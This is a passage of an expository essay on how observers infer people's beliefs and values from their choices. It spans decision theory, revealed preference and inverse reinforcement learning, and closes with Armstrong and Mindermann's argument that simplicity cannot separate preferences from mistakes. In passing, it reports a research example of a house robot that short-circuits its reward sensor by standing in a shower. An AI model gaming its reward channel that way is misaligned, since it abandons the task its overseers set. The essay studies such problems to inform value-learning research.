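for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three requirements. The quantity ad − bc must be positive, or the ranking would be reversed or lost. The factor cV(A) + d must be positive for every proposition that has a desirability, so that no probability becomes negative. And a proposition that is certain to be true must still have a probability of 1.

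Suppose a proposition X and its negation each have a probability of 0.5, and X has a desirability of 1 while not-X has a desirability of −1. Let a and d be 1, b be 0 and c be ½.

| | Probability before | Desirability before | Probability after | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 1 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3 |
| Not-X | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −1 ÷ 0.5 = −2 |
| X or not-X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

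The bottom row is the average of the other two, weighted by probability, and it is still 0 after the change, because 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0. Under both descriptions, the person prefers X to no news, and no news to not-X. But under one she thinks X is as likely as not, while under the other she is fairly confident of X and would be more upset to be wrong.

A drawing shows why this works. Each proposition A is an arrow from the origin to the point (P(A), P(A) × V(A)). The arrow for X ends at (0.5, 0.5) and the arrow for not-X at (0.5, −0.5). If two propositions can't both be true, adding their arrows gives the arrow for "one or the other". The arrows for X and not-X add up to (1, 0), the arrow for certainty. A proposition's desirability is the slope of its arrow, so she prefers whichever of two propositions has the arrow pointing further anticlockwise.

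Bolker's transformation stretches, slants or turns the whole drawing without flipping it over. In the example, the ends of the arrows move to (0.75, 0.5) and (0.25, −0.5). The transformation preserves sums of arrows and their anticlockwise order, so the new drawing represents the same preferences. Her preferences determine that order but not which direction across the page measures probability.

Her preferences limit the choice, since every arrow must still point to the right. If desirabilities run from −1 to 1, with certainty at 0 as in the example, c can be any number between −1 and 1, and X can have any probability strictly between 0 and 1. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, c must be zero and the probabilities are unique.

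The transformation is also less permissive than the rescaling of states, because it must multiply the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same factor. It can change the probabilities only of things that would be good or bad news for her, so if she doesn't care how a fair coin lands, heads is 50% likely on every description.

Some of the alternative descriptions are strange. Suppose the walker thinks rain is 50% likely whether or not she takes her umbrella, and that she is equally likely to take it or leave it. Being without it has a desirability of 1 on a dry day and −1 on a wet one, and having it has a desirability of ½ on a wet day and −½ on a dry one. After the transformation in the table, she thinks a dry day is 75% likely if she leaves the umbrella at home and 37.5% likely if she takes it, as though her decision were evidence about the weather. Under both descriptions,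 she is indifferent between the two acts. An observer could reject the second description because nobody believes this, but he would be assuming something about her beliefs that he can't infer from her preferences.

Changes of mind raise the same problem. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to agents who refine their values as well as their beliefs, and proves a theorem about the value of such refinement that parallels a known result about the value of information. Suppose an agent in this framework comes to value something more while her probabilities stay the same. If we apply the same Bolker transformation before and after the change, her probabilities may appear to have changed too.

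### Hausman's objection to revealed preference

Many economists would say they never meant to infer beliefs. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on observable choices alone, and the programme that followed became known as revealed preference theory. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates Samuelson's programme from two claims that people have attached to it. One is that economists should use only choices as evidence. The other is that preferences, as economists use the word, are nothing more than patterns in choice.

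The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes. In an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An economist who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably mispredict what she eats next. The dependence on belief is especially clear in games, where a player's move depends on what she expects the other players to do. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman thinks that defenders of revealed preference theory had a legitimate wish for testable economics but wrongly took it to forbid any mention of subjective states. He repeats in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) that the theory is "completely untenable".

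The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that beliefs matter but finds Hausman's account of them too coarse. Someone choosing between an apple and a banana may merely suspect that the apple is made of wax. Whether she takes it depends on how strong the suspicion is and how much she would mind being wrong. Schwarz also thinks the objection affects only the branch of the theory that measures how strong preferences are, because the branch that merely ranks goods seems to stipulate that people know what they are choosing. Beck likewise notes that models of consumer choice usually assume correct beliefs. That assumption may be harmless for a shopper buying bread, but it would be false for Sam, and the economist could not tell this from her choice of the green paste.

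An observer can sometimes learn more about a person's preferences by assuming that the person is mistaken. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* describes a man who has just seen a coin land heads six times in a row. He chooses to receive blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and after six tails he chooses the reverse. If he believed the coin was fair, he would have no reason to prefer either arrangement. But if he commits the gambler's fallacy and thinks a change is due, he has assigned blueberries to the outcome he considers more likely, so he presumably likes them better. If he just enjoys betting on changes, an observer can't tell from his choices which berries he prefers.

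Revealed preference theory still has philosophical defenders. They point out that choices are economists' main evidence, and that treating preferences as patterns in choice removes one uncertain inference and keeps economics out of disputes about psychology. Beck replies that economists can have most of these advantages if they treat a preference as an inner state identified by what it does, whatever it is made of. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare such states to electrons, which physicists can't see but take to be real. Treating preferences as inner states seems better, if only because a pattern in choice can't explain the choices that make it up.

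The cases of Mr Smith and the trader show that a defender cannot fully answer Hausman's point by inferring beliefs and preferences together from a large enough set of bets, as Savage did. Telling Sam what was in the dish would reveal her mistake, but no further bet would reveal that Savage's method assigns Mr Smith the wrong probability.

### Ways to recover the beliefs

Some theorists treat constant utility as a convention. Among all the pairs of probabilities and utilities that fit the agent's bets, the observer picks the one in which prizes are worth the same in every state, and calls its probabilities the agent's beliefs. His predictions of the agent's bets are no less accurate, because all the pairs predict the same bets. He could even leave the two factors unseparated and work with the products P(s) × u(x, s), which Baccelli says are enough for many purposes in economics. But Mrs Smith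 wants to know how likely her husband thinks she is to survive, not how he will bet, and the convention gives 67% when he believes 50%. The convention also doesn't determine which prizes to treat as equally valuable in every state, as the dollar and yen bets show.

Others have looked for a richer set of choices. Green and Osband, in *A Revealed Preference Theory for Expected Utility*, suggest that the usual set-up, in which the agent's probabilities stay fixed while her options vary, may be needlessly restrictive for tests. Jacques Drèze considered agents who can affect which state occurs. Rescaling the probabilities works for ordinary bets because N is the same for every act. But if a husband can pay for a better surgeon for his wife, N depends on whether he does, because it is a total over probabilities that the surgeon changes. N then no longer cancels when we compare paying with not paying,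 so descriptions that fit all his bets equally well can predict different choices. For example, if money would be worth less to him after her death, he has a reason to want a better surgeon beyond his wish that she live, and that reason is stronger the richer he is, whereas his wealth makes no such difference if money would be equally useful to him either way.

This method has its own complication, which Baccelli illustrates with one of Drèze's examples. An archer accepts a bet that pays $100 if he misses the target. He may have accepted because he doubts his aim or because he intends to miss. The method also can't help with events the agent can't influence, such as the operation in Baccelli's Mr Smith example.

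In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (1991), Karni and Schmeidler stay within Savage's framework and give conditions for preferences that vary from event to event. Baccelli doubts that any approach of this kind can handle every case. He imagines someone for whom £x is worth x, −x, √x or −√x depending on which of four events occurs, and he knows of no theorem that could recover her probabilities from ordinary choices.

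He prefers an earlier theorem by the same two economists, which uses hypothetical preferences. The observer asks Mr Smith to rank lotteries over outcomes such as "£50, and the operation has succeeded", and states the probabilities in the question, so Mr Smith's own opinion of the operation doesn't affect his answer. Suppose that, at stated odds of 50:50, the downhearted husband would be equally pleased by an extra £1 if his wife lives or an extra £2 if she dies. Money is then half as useful to him after her death. The observer already knows that in real bets the husband is indifferent between £1 if she lives and £2 if she dies. Since these two prizes are worth the same to him, the observer can infer that he thinks each outcome 50% likely.

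The method reveals less about the devastated husband. It shows that he ignores bets on his wife's death because he wouldn't care about the money if she died, not because he thinks her death is impossible. But it doesn't determine how likely he thinks her death is.

The rankings must also be consistent with each other, so Mr Smith's preferences about money, supposing that his wife has died, must be the same in the hypothetical lotteries as in his real bets. Some of the comparisons could never be choices. He may well prefer "£100, and the operation has succeeded" to "£0, and the operation has failed", but nobody can offer him that choice, because he would have to be able to decide whether the operation succeeds. Baccelli accepts this drawback and argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices, at least when the agent can't influence the events in question. His argument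 covers every case in which different pairs of probabilities and utilities fit exactly the same choices, but for the cases that break Savage's conditions it rests partly on the lack of a better theorem.

If the observer is going to ask hypothetical questions, he could also ask Mr Smith directly how likely the operation is to succeed. One tradition in probability theory takes people's judgements of what is more likely as its basic data, and economists who survey expectations ask such questions on a large scale. Economists have traditionally preferred bets because they want the beliefs a person is ready to act on, and what Mr Smith tells his wife might be kinder than what he thinks. Paying him for an accurate forecast wouldn't remove the problem, because the payment is itself a bet, and the money would be worth less to him if she died.

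## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about beliefs

Mr Smith could at least tell an observer what he thought of his wife's chances, but people often can't say what they want in enough detail for a machine to act on it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of driving, where even a cooperative person might find it very hard to describe her incentives. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an attempt to infer those incentives from how she drives.

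Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. The observer knows the states, the actions and the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process. He also sees the agent's policy, assumes that it is the best one available to her, and looks for the reward function that makes it the best. The agent usually gives less weight to later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The long-run value of taking action a in state s is then

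Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the agent's probability that state s′ comes next, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. As in the expected utility formula, immediate reward and belief have separate symbols, but V already depends on both.

A policy is optimal if, in every state, no action has a higher Q than the one the policy chooses. In Amin and Singh's restatement of Ng and Russell's result, this condition gives the observer a linear inequality for each state and action, and any reward function that satisfies all of them explains the policy. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one policy to another and so might follow the observed one.

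### Softmax choice

Real people don't do the same thing every time. Suppose a commuter can drive to work by a short road or by a longer one along the coast, and takes the longer road on 73% of mornings. If she always chose the better road, she would mix the two only when they were exactly equal in value, and that wouldn't explain why the figure is 73%. Many IRL methods therefore assume softmax choice, in which the probability of an action rises with the exponential of its value:

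π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / σ)

The sum runs over all the actions b available in the state, and σ measures how noisy the choices are. When σ is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action. When it is very large, she chooses almost at random. (Many authors call the model Boltzmann rationality. Versions of it differ in whether the agent allows for noise in her own later choices.)

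Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine learning researchers derived this formula from different assumptions. Economists assume that the commuter picks the better road every morning, but that the observer can't see everything that makes it better, such as a need to buy petrol on the way. Machine learning researchers assume that the agent gets an extra reward for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would want to be unpredictable, but both sets of assumptions lead to the same choice probabilities.

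To learn about values from the formula, the observer divides the probability of one action by that of another. The two have the same denominator, which cancels. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by σ then gives

σ log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

For the commuter, 0.73 ÷ 0.27 is about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. If we choose units in which σ is 1, the longer road is worth 1 more to her than the shorter one. The roads could be worth 4 and 3, or −2 and −3, since only the difference is set. That difference is in long-run value, so it includes the value of whatever she expects to happen after she chooses.

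### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Suppose for now that the observer knows the agent's transition model and discount factor. Several reward functions will still fit. As with utilities, the observer can change the unit and the zero point of the rewards freely. (With softmax choice, doubling the rewards would make the agent more consistent, but doubling σ as well would hide the change.)

A less obvious change is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any number h(s) for each state, and replace the reward r with

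r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and h is 5 for the coast road and 0 everywhere else. Turning on to the coast road now earns the commuter an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. One step later she loses 5 when she leaves it, which is also worth 4.5 after discounting when she decides whether to turn. The two cancel, so she drives as she did before. In general, the additions along any route cancel except for the −h(s) at the start. Every action available in a state loses that same amount, so the differences in value between actions don't change, and the softmax formula depends only on those differences.

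Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for a softmax agent with a known transition model, discount factor and σ, no other ambiguity remains. The rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state, and turns out to be the value the agent places on being there. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the four actions in a state must add up to 1. That leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state.

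The simplest choice is to set v to zero, which makes the reward σ log π(a | s). This treats the agent as never looking ahead and enjoying whatever it does often. For a patient who goes to the dentist twice a year, this reward would fit her behaviour perfectly but imply that she likes having her teeth drilled. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly treat the agent as short-sighted in this way. Economists often choose v indirectly, by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call that assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the model can still fit every observed choice while giving the wrong rewards.

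None of this matters much while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the agent follows the softmax model, all the rewards that fit her policy rank every policy in the same order in that environment. Rawat and Rust describe a reward function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Predicting which roads travellers will take in familiar conditions doesn't require knowing whether they avoid a road because they dislike it or because they wrongly expect traffic there.

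But people often want a reward function because conditions are going to change. Denmark, for example, has long had very high taxes on new cars, so its records contain little evidence of what drivers would do if the taxes fell, and economists estimated drivers' preferences to predict this. Rewards that were interchangeable in the old environment can lead to different behaviour in the new one. In the coast road example, r′ gives the commuter 4.5 for making the turn, because the turn used to lead to the coast. If a diversion now sends everyone who turns there on to an inland road, a commuter with reward r′ still gets the 4.5 but no longer incurs the loss of 5 that cancelled it. This gives the commuter a reason to make the turn that r would not.

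### Observing the agent in several environments

A change of environment can also help the observer, provided he gets to watch. Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour fails to determine a reward. Differences of unit and zero point remain whatever the observer does. Other differences remain only because he hasn't yet seen the right behaviour. An experimental psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse can rebuild its maze and watch again. Amin and Singh prove that if she could impose any transition probabilities she liked on a fixed set of states and actions, a small number of well-chosen experiments would settle everything except the unit and the zero point. (They set aside the mouse that cares about nothing, since it could imitate any other mouse.)

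Cao and colleagues show that observing a softmax agent in two environments is usually enough to identify its reward. Their formula gives the reward in each environment in terms of an unknown v. If the reward is the same in both, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 linear equations in 20 unknowns, the 10 values of v for each environment. The equations determine the reward up to a constant as long as the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. Two different discount factors can also be enough. If the environments are nearly alike, however, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

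The observer has to supply the transition probabilities in these equations. Cao and colleagues suggest counting how often each action leads to each state. Over a long enough period, these frequencies converge on the *true* probabilities, but the agent chose its actions using its own estimates. Suppose the psychologist opens a shortcut to the cheese, and the mouse keeps to the old route because it hasn't noticed the shortcut. If she assumes the mouse knows about it, she will misread the mouse's motives. Building more mazes won't correct the mistake if she makes the same assumption in each.

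### Without rational expectations

Economists call this assumption rational expectations: an agent's beliefs about what follows from her actions match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption, and their count of the unknowns shows how much work it does. If |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, they count

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

unknown quantities. The 1 is the discount factor, the middle term counts the rewards (once the reward of one action in each state has been fixed), and the last term counts the transition probabilities. With 10 states and 4 actions the total is 1 + 30 + 400 = 431, to be inferred from a policy that contains 30 independent numbers.

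The total is slightly too high. After any given state and action, the probabilities of the ten possible next states must add up to 1, so only nine of them are free. There are therefore 360 unknown probabilities instead of 400, and 391 unknowns in all. That is still 13 for every quantity the observer can see. Knowing the transition model and the discount factor would remove all but 30. More environments don't help by themselves, because each one adds 30 observations and, unless the agent's beliefs about the old environment carry over to the new one, another 360 unknown probabilities. (The observer can also work in the other direction where he can safely assume the reward, as with tennis players who want to win the game, and infer beliefs from their choices.)

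Counting shows that there will be many answers, but the formula from Cao and colleagues implies a stronger result. It works for *any* transition model, so whatever beliefs the observer attributes to a softmax agent, it gives a reward function that explains her policy. The forum reader who claimed that every policy is consistent with every state of belief was therefore right about these agents. The rewards needn't be convoluted either. If v is zero, the transition probabilities drop out of the formula, so the patient who likes the drill could believe anything about what dentists do for teeth.

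The commuter's case is less extreme, since the observer knows more about her. Suppose he knows that the extra distance costs her 2 and that finding the short road closed would cost her 10. He doesn't know how much she enjoys the scenery on the coast road, g, or what probability q she gives to a closure. The coast road is then worth g − 2 to her and the short road −10q. Her choices show that the gap is 1, so

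g + 10q = 3

One solution is that the scenery is worth 3 to her and she never worries about closures. Another is that she doesn't care about scenery and thinks there is a 30% chance that the short road is closed. Combinations in between also work, such as scenery worth 1 and a 20% chance. Watching more ordinary mornings will only help the observer measure the 73% more precisely.

A report that the short road is open can separate the two readings. Believing it doesn't change the scenery lover's choices. For the worrier, it makes the coast road worth 2 less than the short one, so the softmax formula gives the coast road a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or about 12%. Fog that hides the view changes the scenery lover's choices but not the worrier's.

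| | Share of mornings on the longer road: loves scenery, no fear of closure | Share of mornings on the longer road: no love of scenery, expects closure 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No news | 73% | 73% |
| Report that the short road is open | 73% | 12% |
| Report that the short road is closed | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Fog hides the view | 12% | 73% |

The observer learns almost nothing by reporting a closure, because either kind of commuter would then take the coast road. If the commuter still takes the coast road after a report that the other road is open, she may love the scenery, or she may not trust the report. To tell which, the observer has to assume something about how news changes her beliefs. That assumption is weaker than rational expectations, but the observer can't infer it from her choice of road.

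If the observer had assumed rational expectations, he would have had an answer straight away, though possibly a bad one. Suppose the short road is really closed one morning in twenty. He sets q to 5% and calculates that the scenery is worth 2.5 to her. If she is in fact the worrier, he has mistaken an exaggerated fear of closures for a love of the coast. A navigation app that acted on this inferred preference would keep sending her the long way round, at a cost of 2 each morning, when the short road would cost her only 0.5 on average. Showing her the closure figures would have helped her more.

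### How much a small error can matter

No observer will have exactly the right model of how a person's wants and beliefs turn into actions. Skalse and Abate examine whether an observer with a nearly right model will still infer a nearly right reward. For the standard models, they find that it depends on what the observer has got wrong.

Misjudging the noise in an agent's choices usually does little harm. An observer who correctly assumes softmax choice but has the wrong noise parameter σ will still rank all policies correctly. An observer who only wants to identify the best policy can also be wrong about the pattern of the noise, as long as the agent takes the best actions most often. But an observer who assumes that the agent never makes mistakes can be misled by a single one.

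Errors about the agent's beliefs can distort the inferred reward far more. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. They prove that if the observer's transition model differs from the agent's, however slightly, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, and at that distance the two are nearly unrelated. They also find that a mild error about the discount factor can lead to very large errors in the reward.

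The commuter shows how this can happen. Her rewards on the short road could also include a bonus of 700 for finding it closed and a penalty of 300 for finding it open. If she thinks a closure is 30% likely, these additions are worth 0.3 × 700 − 0.7 × 300 = 0, so she behaves exactly as she would without them. An observer who sees only her behaviour can't rule them out. But the additions are so large that a small change in the probability stops them from cancelling. At 31%, they are worth 217 − 207 = 10, which far outweighs everything else she cares about.

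Nobody has a reward function like that, and an observer can rule it out. If he fixes everything except the value of the scenery, as in the example above, an error of one percentage point in q shifts his estimate of g by only 0.1. In experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. The theorems concern what the data can guarantee without further assumptions. In practice, the observer protects himself from large errors by restricting which rewards he will consider, but those restrictions are assumptions about the agent's values, which he was hoping to learn from her behaviour.

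Skalse and Abate also show that in any model where behaviour varies smoothly with reward, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a completely wrong reward. But they point out that the proof relies on agents who are almost indifferent to everything. Such an agent behaves almost identically whether she slightly prefers one outcome or its opposite. The problem may not arise for agents with stronger preferences.

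### Agents who discount inconsistently

The formula for Q also assumes that the agent discounts exponentially, with weights of γ^t. Psychologists and economists have found that hyperbolic discounting, with weights of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive number k, usually describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. With k equal to 1, the three steps of the plan have weights of 1, ½ and ⅓, so at the start the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 and buying a membership looks worthwhile. Once the person has bought it, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away. The rest of the plan is then worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would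 rather go home.

Her next step depends on how she deals with this reversal. A resolute person sticks to her plan and exercises. A naïve one buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees that she would go home and never buys it. All three have the same rewards and the same discount function, so an observer who sees only an unused membership needs to know which kind of person she is before inferring anything about how much she values being fit.

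Even if he knows that and her discount function, the reward remains ambiguous. Skalse and Abate prove that, for each kind of agent and nearly every environment that ends within a fixed number of steps, some other reward function would produce the same behaviour but lead to a different best policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when the exponential rate matches the agent's discounting over the first step. So an assistant trying to help the gym member can't determine from her behaviour alone what she would choose if she weighed the future consistently.

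The naïve member also has a false belief, but the transition model doesn't contain it. She is wrong about what she herself will do tomorrow, though she may know exactly what the gym charges and what exercise would do for her. An observer could therefore assume that she has perfectly rational expectations about the world and still wrongly infer from her membership that she meant to waste her money.

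## Why simplicity does not separate preferences from mistakes

A transition model does not represent the gym member's false belief about herself, forgetfulness, or a failure to think far enough ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put all of a person's beliefs, true or false, into one component, the planner, along with her biases and the limits of her reasoning. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so a person with planner p and reward function R has the policy π = p(R). For instance, the commuter who fears closures has a planner that puts the chance of a closure at 30% and a reward function that ignores scenery. The commuter who loves the coast has a different planner and a different reward function, yet the two behave the same way on ordinary mornings.

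Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer could work out p and R from π. To make his task as easy as possible, they assume he knows the true environment and the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Watching her longer would teach him nothing, because he can already predict everything she does.

### Any reward function fits any policy

He still can't recover her reward function. Theorem 1 in the paper states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner p that returns π for every reward function, including R.

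Just as an observer could attribute any beliefs to the softmax agents in the previous section by adjusting the reward function, he can attribute any values to a person by adjusting the planner. Observing her in more environments doesn't help, because the planner also determines how she responds to each of them. However often the psychologist rebuilt her maze, the mouse might still be an animal that hates cheese and always heads for what it hates. A report that the short road was open separated the two commuters only on the assumption that both would use the news sensibly. If road reports flustered the scenery lover, she might give up the coast on the same mornings as the worrier. Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

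This would matter less if an assistant could hedge by acting in a way that turned out well whatever the person wanted. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a theorem that limits such hedging. They studied agents that receive faulty reward signals, such as a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. If any fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false signal is the one from the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann replace the faulty sensor with a fallible person, whose behaviour is a distorted signal of what she wants.

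The theorem concerns regret, which is how much less the assistant's policy earns than the best policy would, measured by the person's true reward function. Suppose that under some reward function R, the assistant's best available policy earns 10 and its worst earns −10, and that no other reward function has a wider gap. The largest possible regret is then 20. If the assistant's actual policy earns 4 and R is the true reward function, the regret is 6. But the reversed function −R fits the person's behaviour too. Under −R, the same policy earns −4 and the best one earns 10, so the regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for any policy, so at least one of them is 10 or more. No policy can therefore guarantee a regret below half the worst possible.

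In this example, the assistant can limit its regret to 10 whether the truth is R or −R by earning 0 in both cases, which amounts to not helping. If it commits to R and the truth is −R, its regret is 20. This risk matters only if we take seriously the possibility that a person wants the opposite of everything she seems to want. Dismissing that possibility is reasonable, but it already requires an assumption about her.

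The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published its reviews of an earlier draft of the paper. One reviewer thought that carrying over the regret theorem from Everitt and colleagues took little work, and that the argument about simplicity was the important part.

### Five explanations of a losing move

When several theories fit their data, scientists usually choose a simple one, a rule of thumb called Occam's razor. A planner that turns every reward function into the same policy seems like the kind of contrived theory this rule should exclude.

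A chess player takes a pawn with the rook that was guarding her back row, and her opponent checkmates her on the next move. The reasonable explanation is that she wanted to win and overlooked the mate. Someone who saw only this move might also wonder whether she was letting a young opponent win, but her careful defence in other games would count against that. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three further explanations, which they call degenerate, that fit *every* game she plays.

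The indifferent planner from the proof of Theorem 1 is paired with a reward of zero everywhere. On this account, the player doesn't want anything. She took the pawn because that is what she does in that position, and she would have taken it whatever she wanted.

The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward and never looks ahead. Its partner is a reward function that pays for doing what was done:

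R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

In the position with the rook, taking the pawn has a reward of 1 and every other move has a reward of 0. The player wanted to take the pawn, took it, and made no mistake.

The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and it is paired with the reward function −R_π, which gives −1 for taking the pawn and 0 for every other move. On this reading, the player wanted to make any move except taking the pawn, and she took it because she always chooses the move she likes least.

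One can also reverse the reasonable explanation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function and then plans as p would, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) fits a policy, then (−p, −R) fits it too, because the two minus signs cancel. In this version, the player wants to lose but plans as if she wanted to win. All her good moves were mistakes, and overlooking the mate got her the loss she wanted.

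| Explanation | What she wants | Was taking the pawn a mistake? | How an assistant would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | To win | Yes | Warn her about the mate |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | No | Nothing it did would matter |
| Greedy planner, R_π | To make the very moves she makes | No | Let her take the pawn |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | To make any other moves | Yes, like all her moves | Make her play something else |
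| Reversed | To lose | No | Help her get checkmated |

### Why short descriptions don't exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Let (p, R) be any pair that fits the player's policy. A program that outputs p and R needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to output the policy. A program that outputs the policy needs only a short addition to output a degenerate pair, such as "the planner ignores the reward function and returns this policy, and the reward is zero". It follows that

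K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of the extra instructions. The inequality is true of every pair that fits, including the simplest, so the degenerate pairs are never more than c above the minimum.

Degenerate explanations add so little complexity because any explanation of the player's moves must reproduce those moves. If the shortest way to do so is to simulate her wish to win and her blind spots, a degenerate program can run the same simulation, output the resulting move, and record that she wanted nothing.

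The reversed pair is even easier to construct. Adding two minus signs turns a program for (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R), and the same step turns it back. The complexities of the two pairs can therefore differ by at most the length of the code for that step, however complicated the player is.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting running time seems to penalise the greedy planner, which has to evaluate R_π for every legal move and run the whole policy each time. But a planner that has access to the program for R_π could detect its form and run the policy only once, and the indifferent planner is no slower than the policy anyway. Asking for a simple reward function doesn't exclude the zero reward, and asking for a simple planner doesn't exclude the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex might still allow a mixed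 explanation, in which the player is indifferent when she plays white and greedy when she plays black.

These results are only partly formal, because the size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Translating between languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign have short programs. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language. A NeurIPS reviewer also pointed out that the number of pairs "among the simplest" grows exponentially with the constant, so the result means little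 unless the constant is small.

### Could the reasonable explanation be the shortest?

The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be, but not that the reasonable pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and support this with informal arguments.

Their main argument is that a reasonable pair is complex because it contains a description of the person's mistakes. From her planner and reward function, one could calculate how much reward she lost by each of her moves in every position. In the degenerate pairs this description is trivial, because the loss is always 0 or always 1. In real people it would be intricate. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable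 planner would have to get such quantities right. They add that thinkers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

This argument has a gap, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available if the behaviour is complicated too. Perhaps brains do contain something like goals and a fallible process for pursuing them, and the shortest program for the chess player's moves would simulate that process. If so, the program would need little extra code to output the reasonable pair and identify her mistakes. The long search for an account of rationality is also weak evidence that the account must be complicated, since physics is unfinished too and few people conclude that its laws must be complicated. The NeurIPS reviewer at first called an earlier version of the assumption strong and unjustified, though the explanation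 given later seemed convincing.

Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would favour the reasonable pair only by a small and rather arbitrary margin. A standard way of turning simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit in its shortest program. If the reversed pair needs 10 more bits than the reasonable one, it starts out about 1,000 times less probable. But this difference depends on the programming language. In a language whose built-in search instruction finds the lowest value instead of the highest, the difference could disappear or favour the reversed pair. No observation could change the ratio, because both pairs predict the same moves.

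*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, compares preferences with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, evidence will never change their relative probability, but this does no harm because a physicist can use either one. Preferences are different because an assistant would act on the reward function itself. An assistant that adopted the reversed pair would predict the chess player's moves perfectly but would help her lose.

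### Christiano's argument from accuracy

Predictive accuracy can't identify the right explanation of a person's behaviour either. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues this without relying on program length. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and he thinks it is still wide open.

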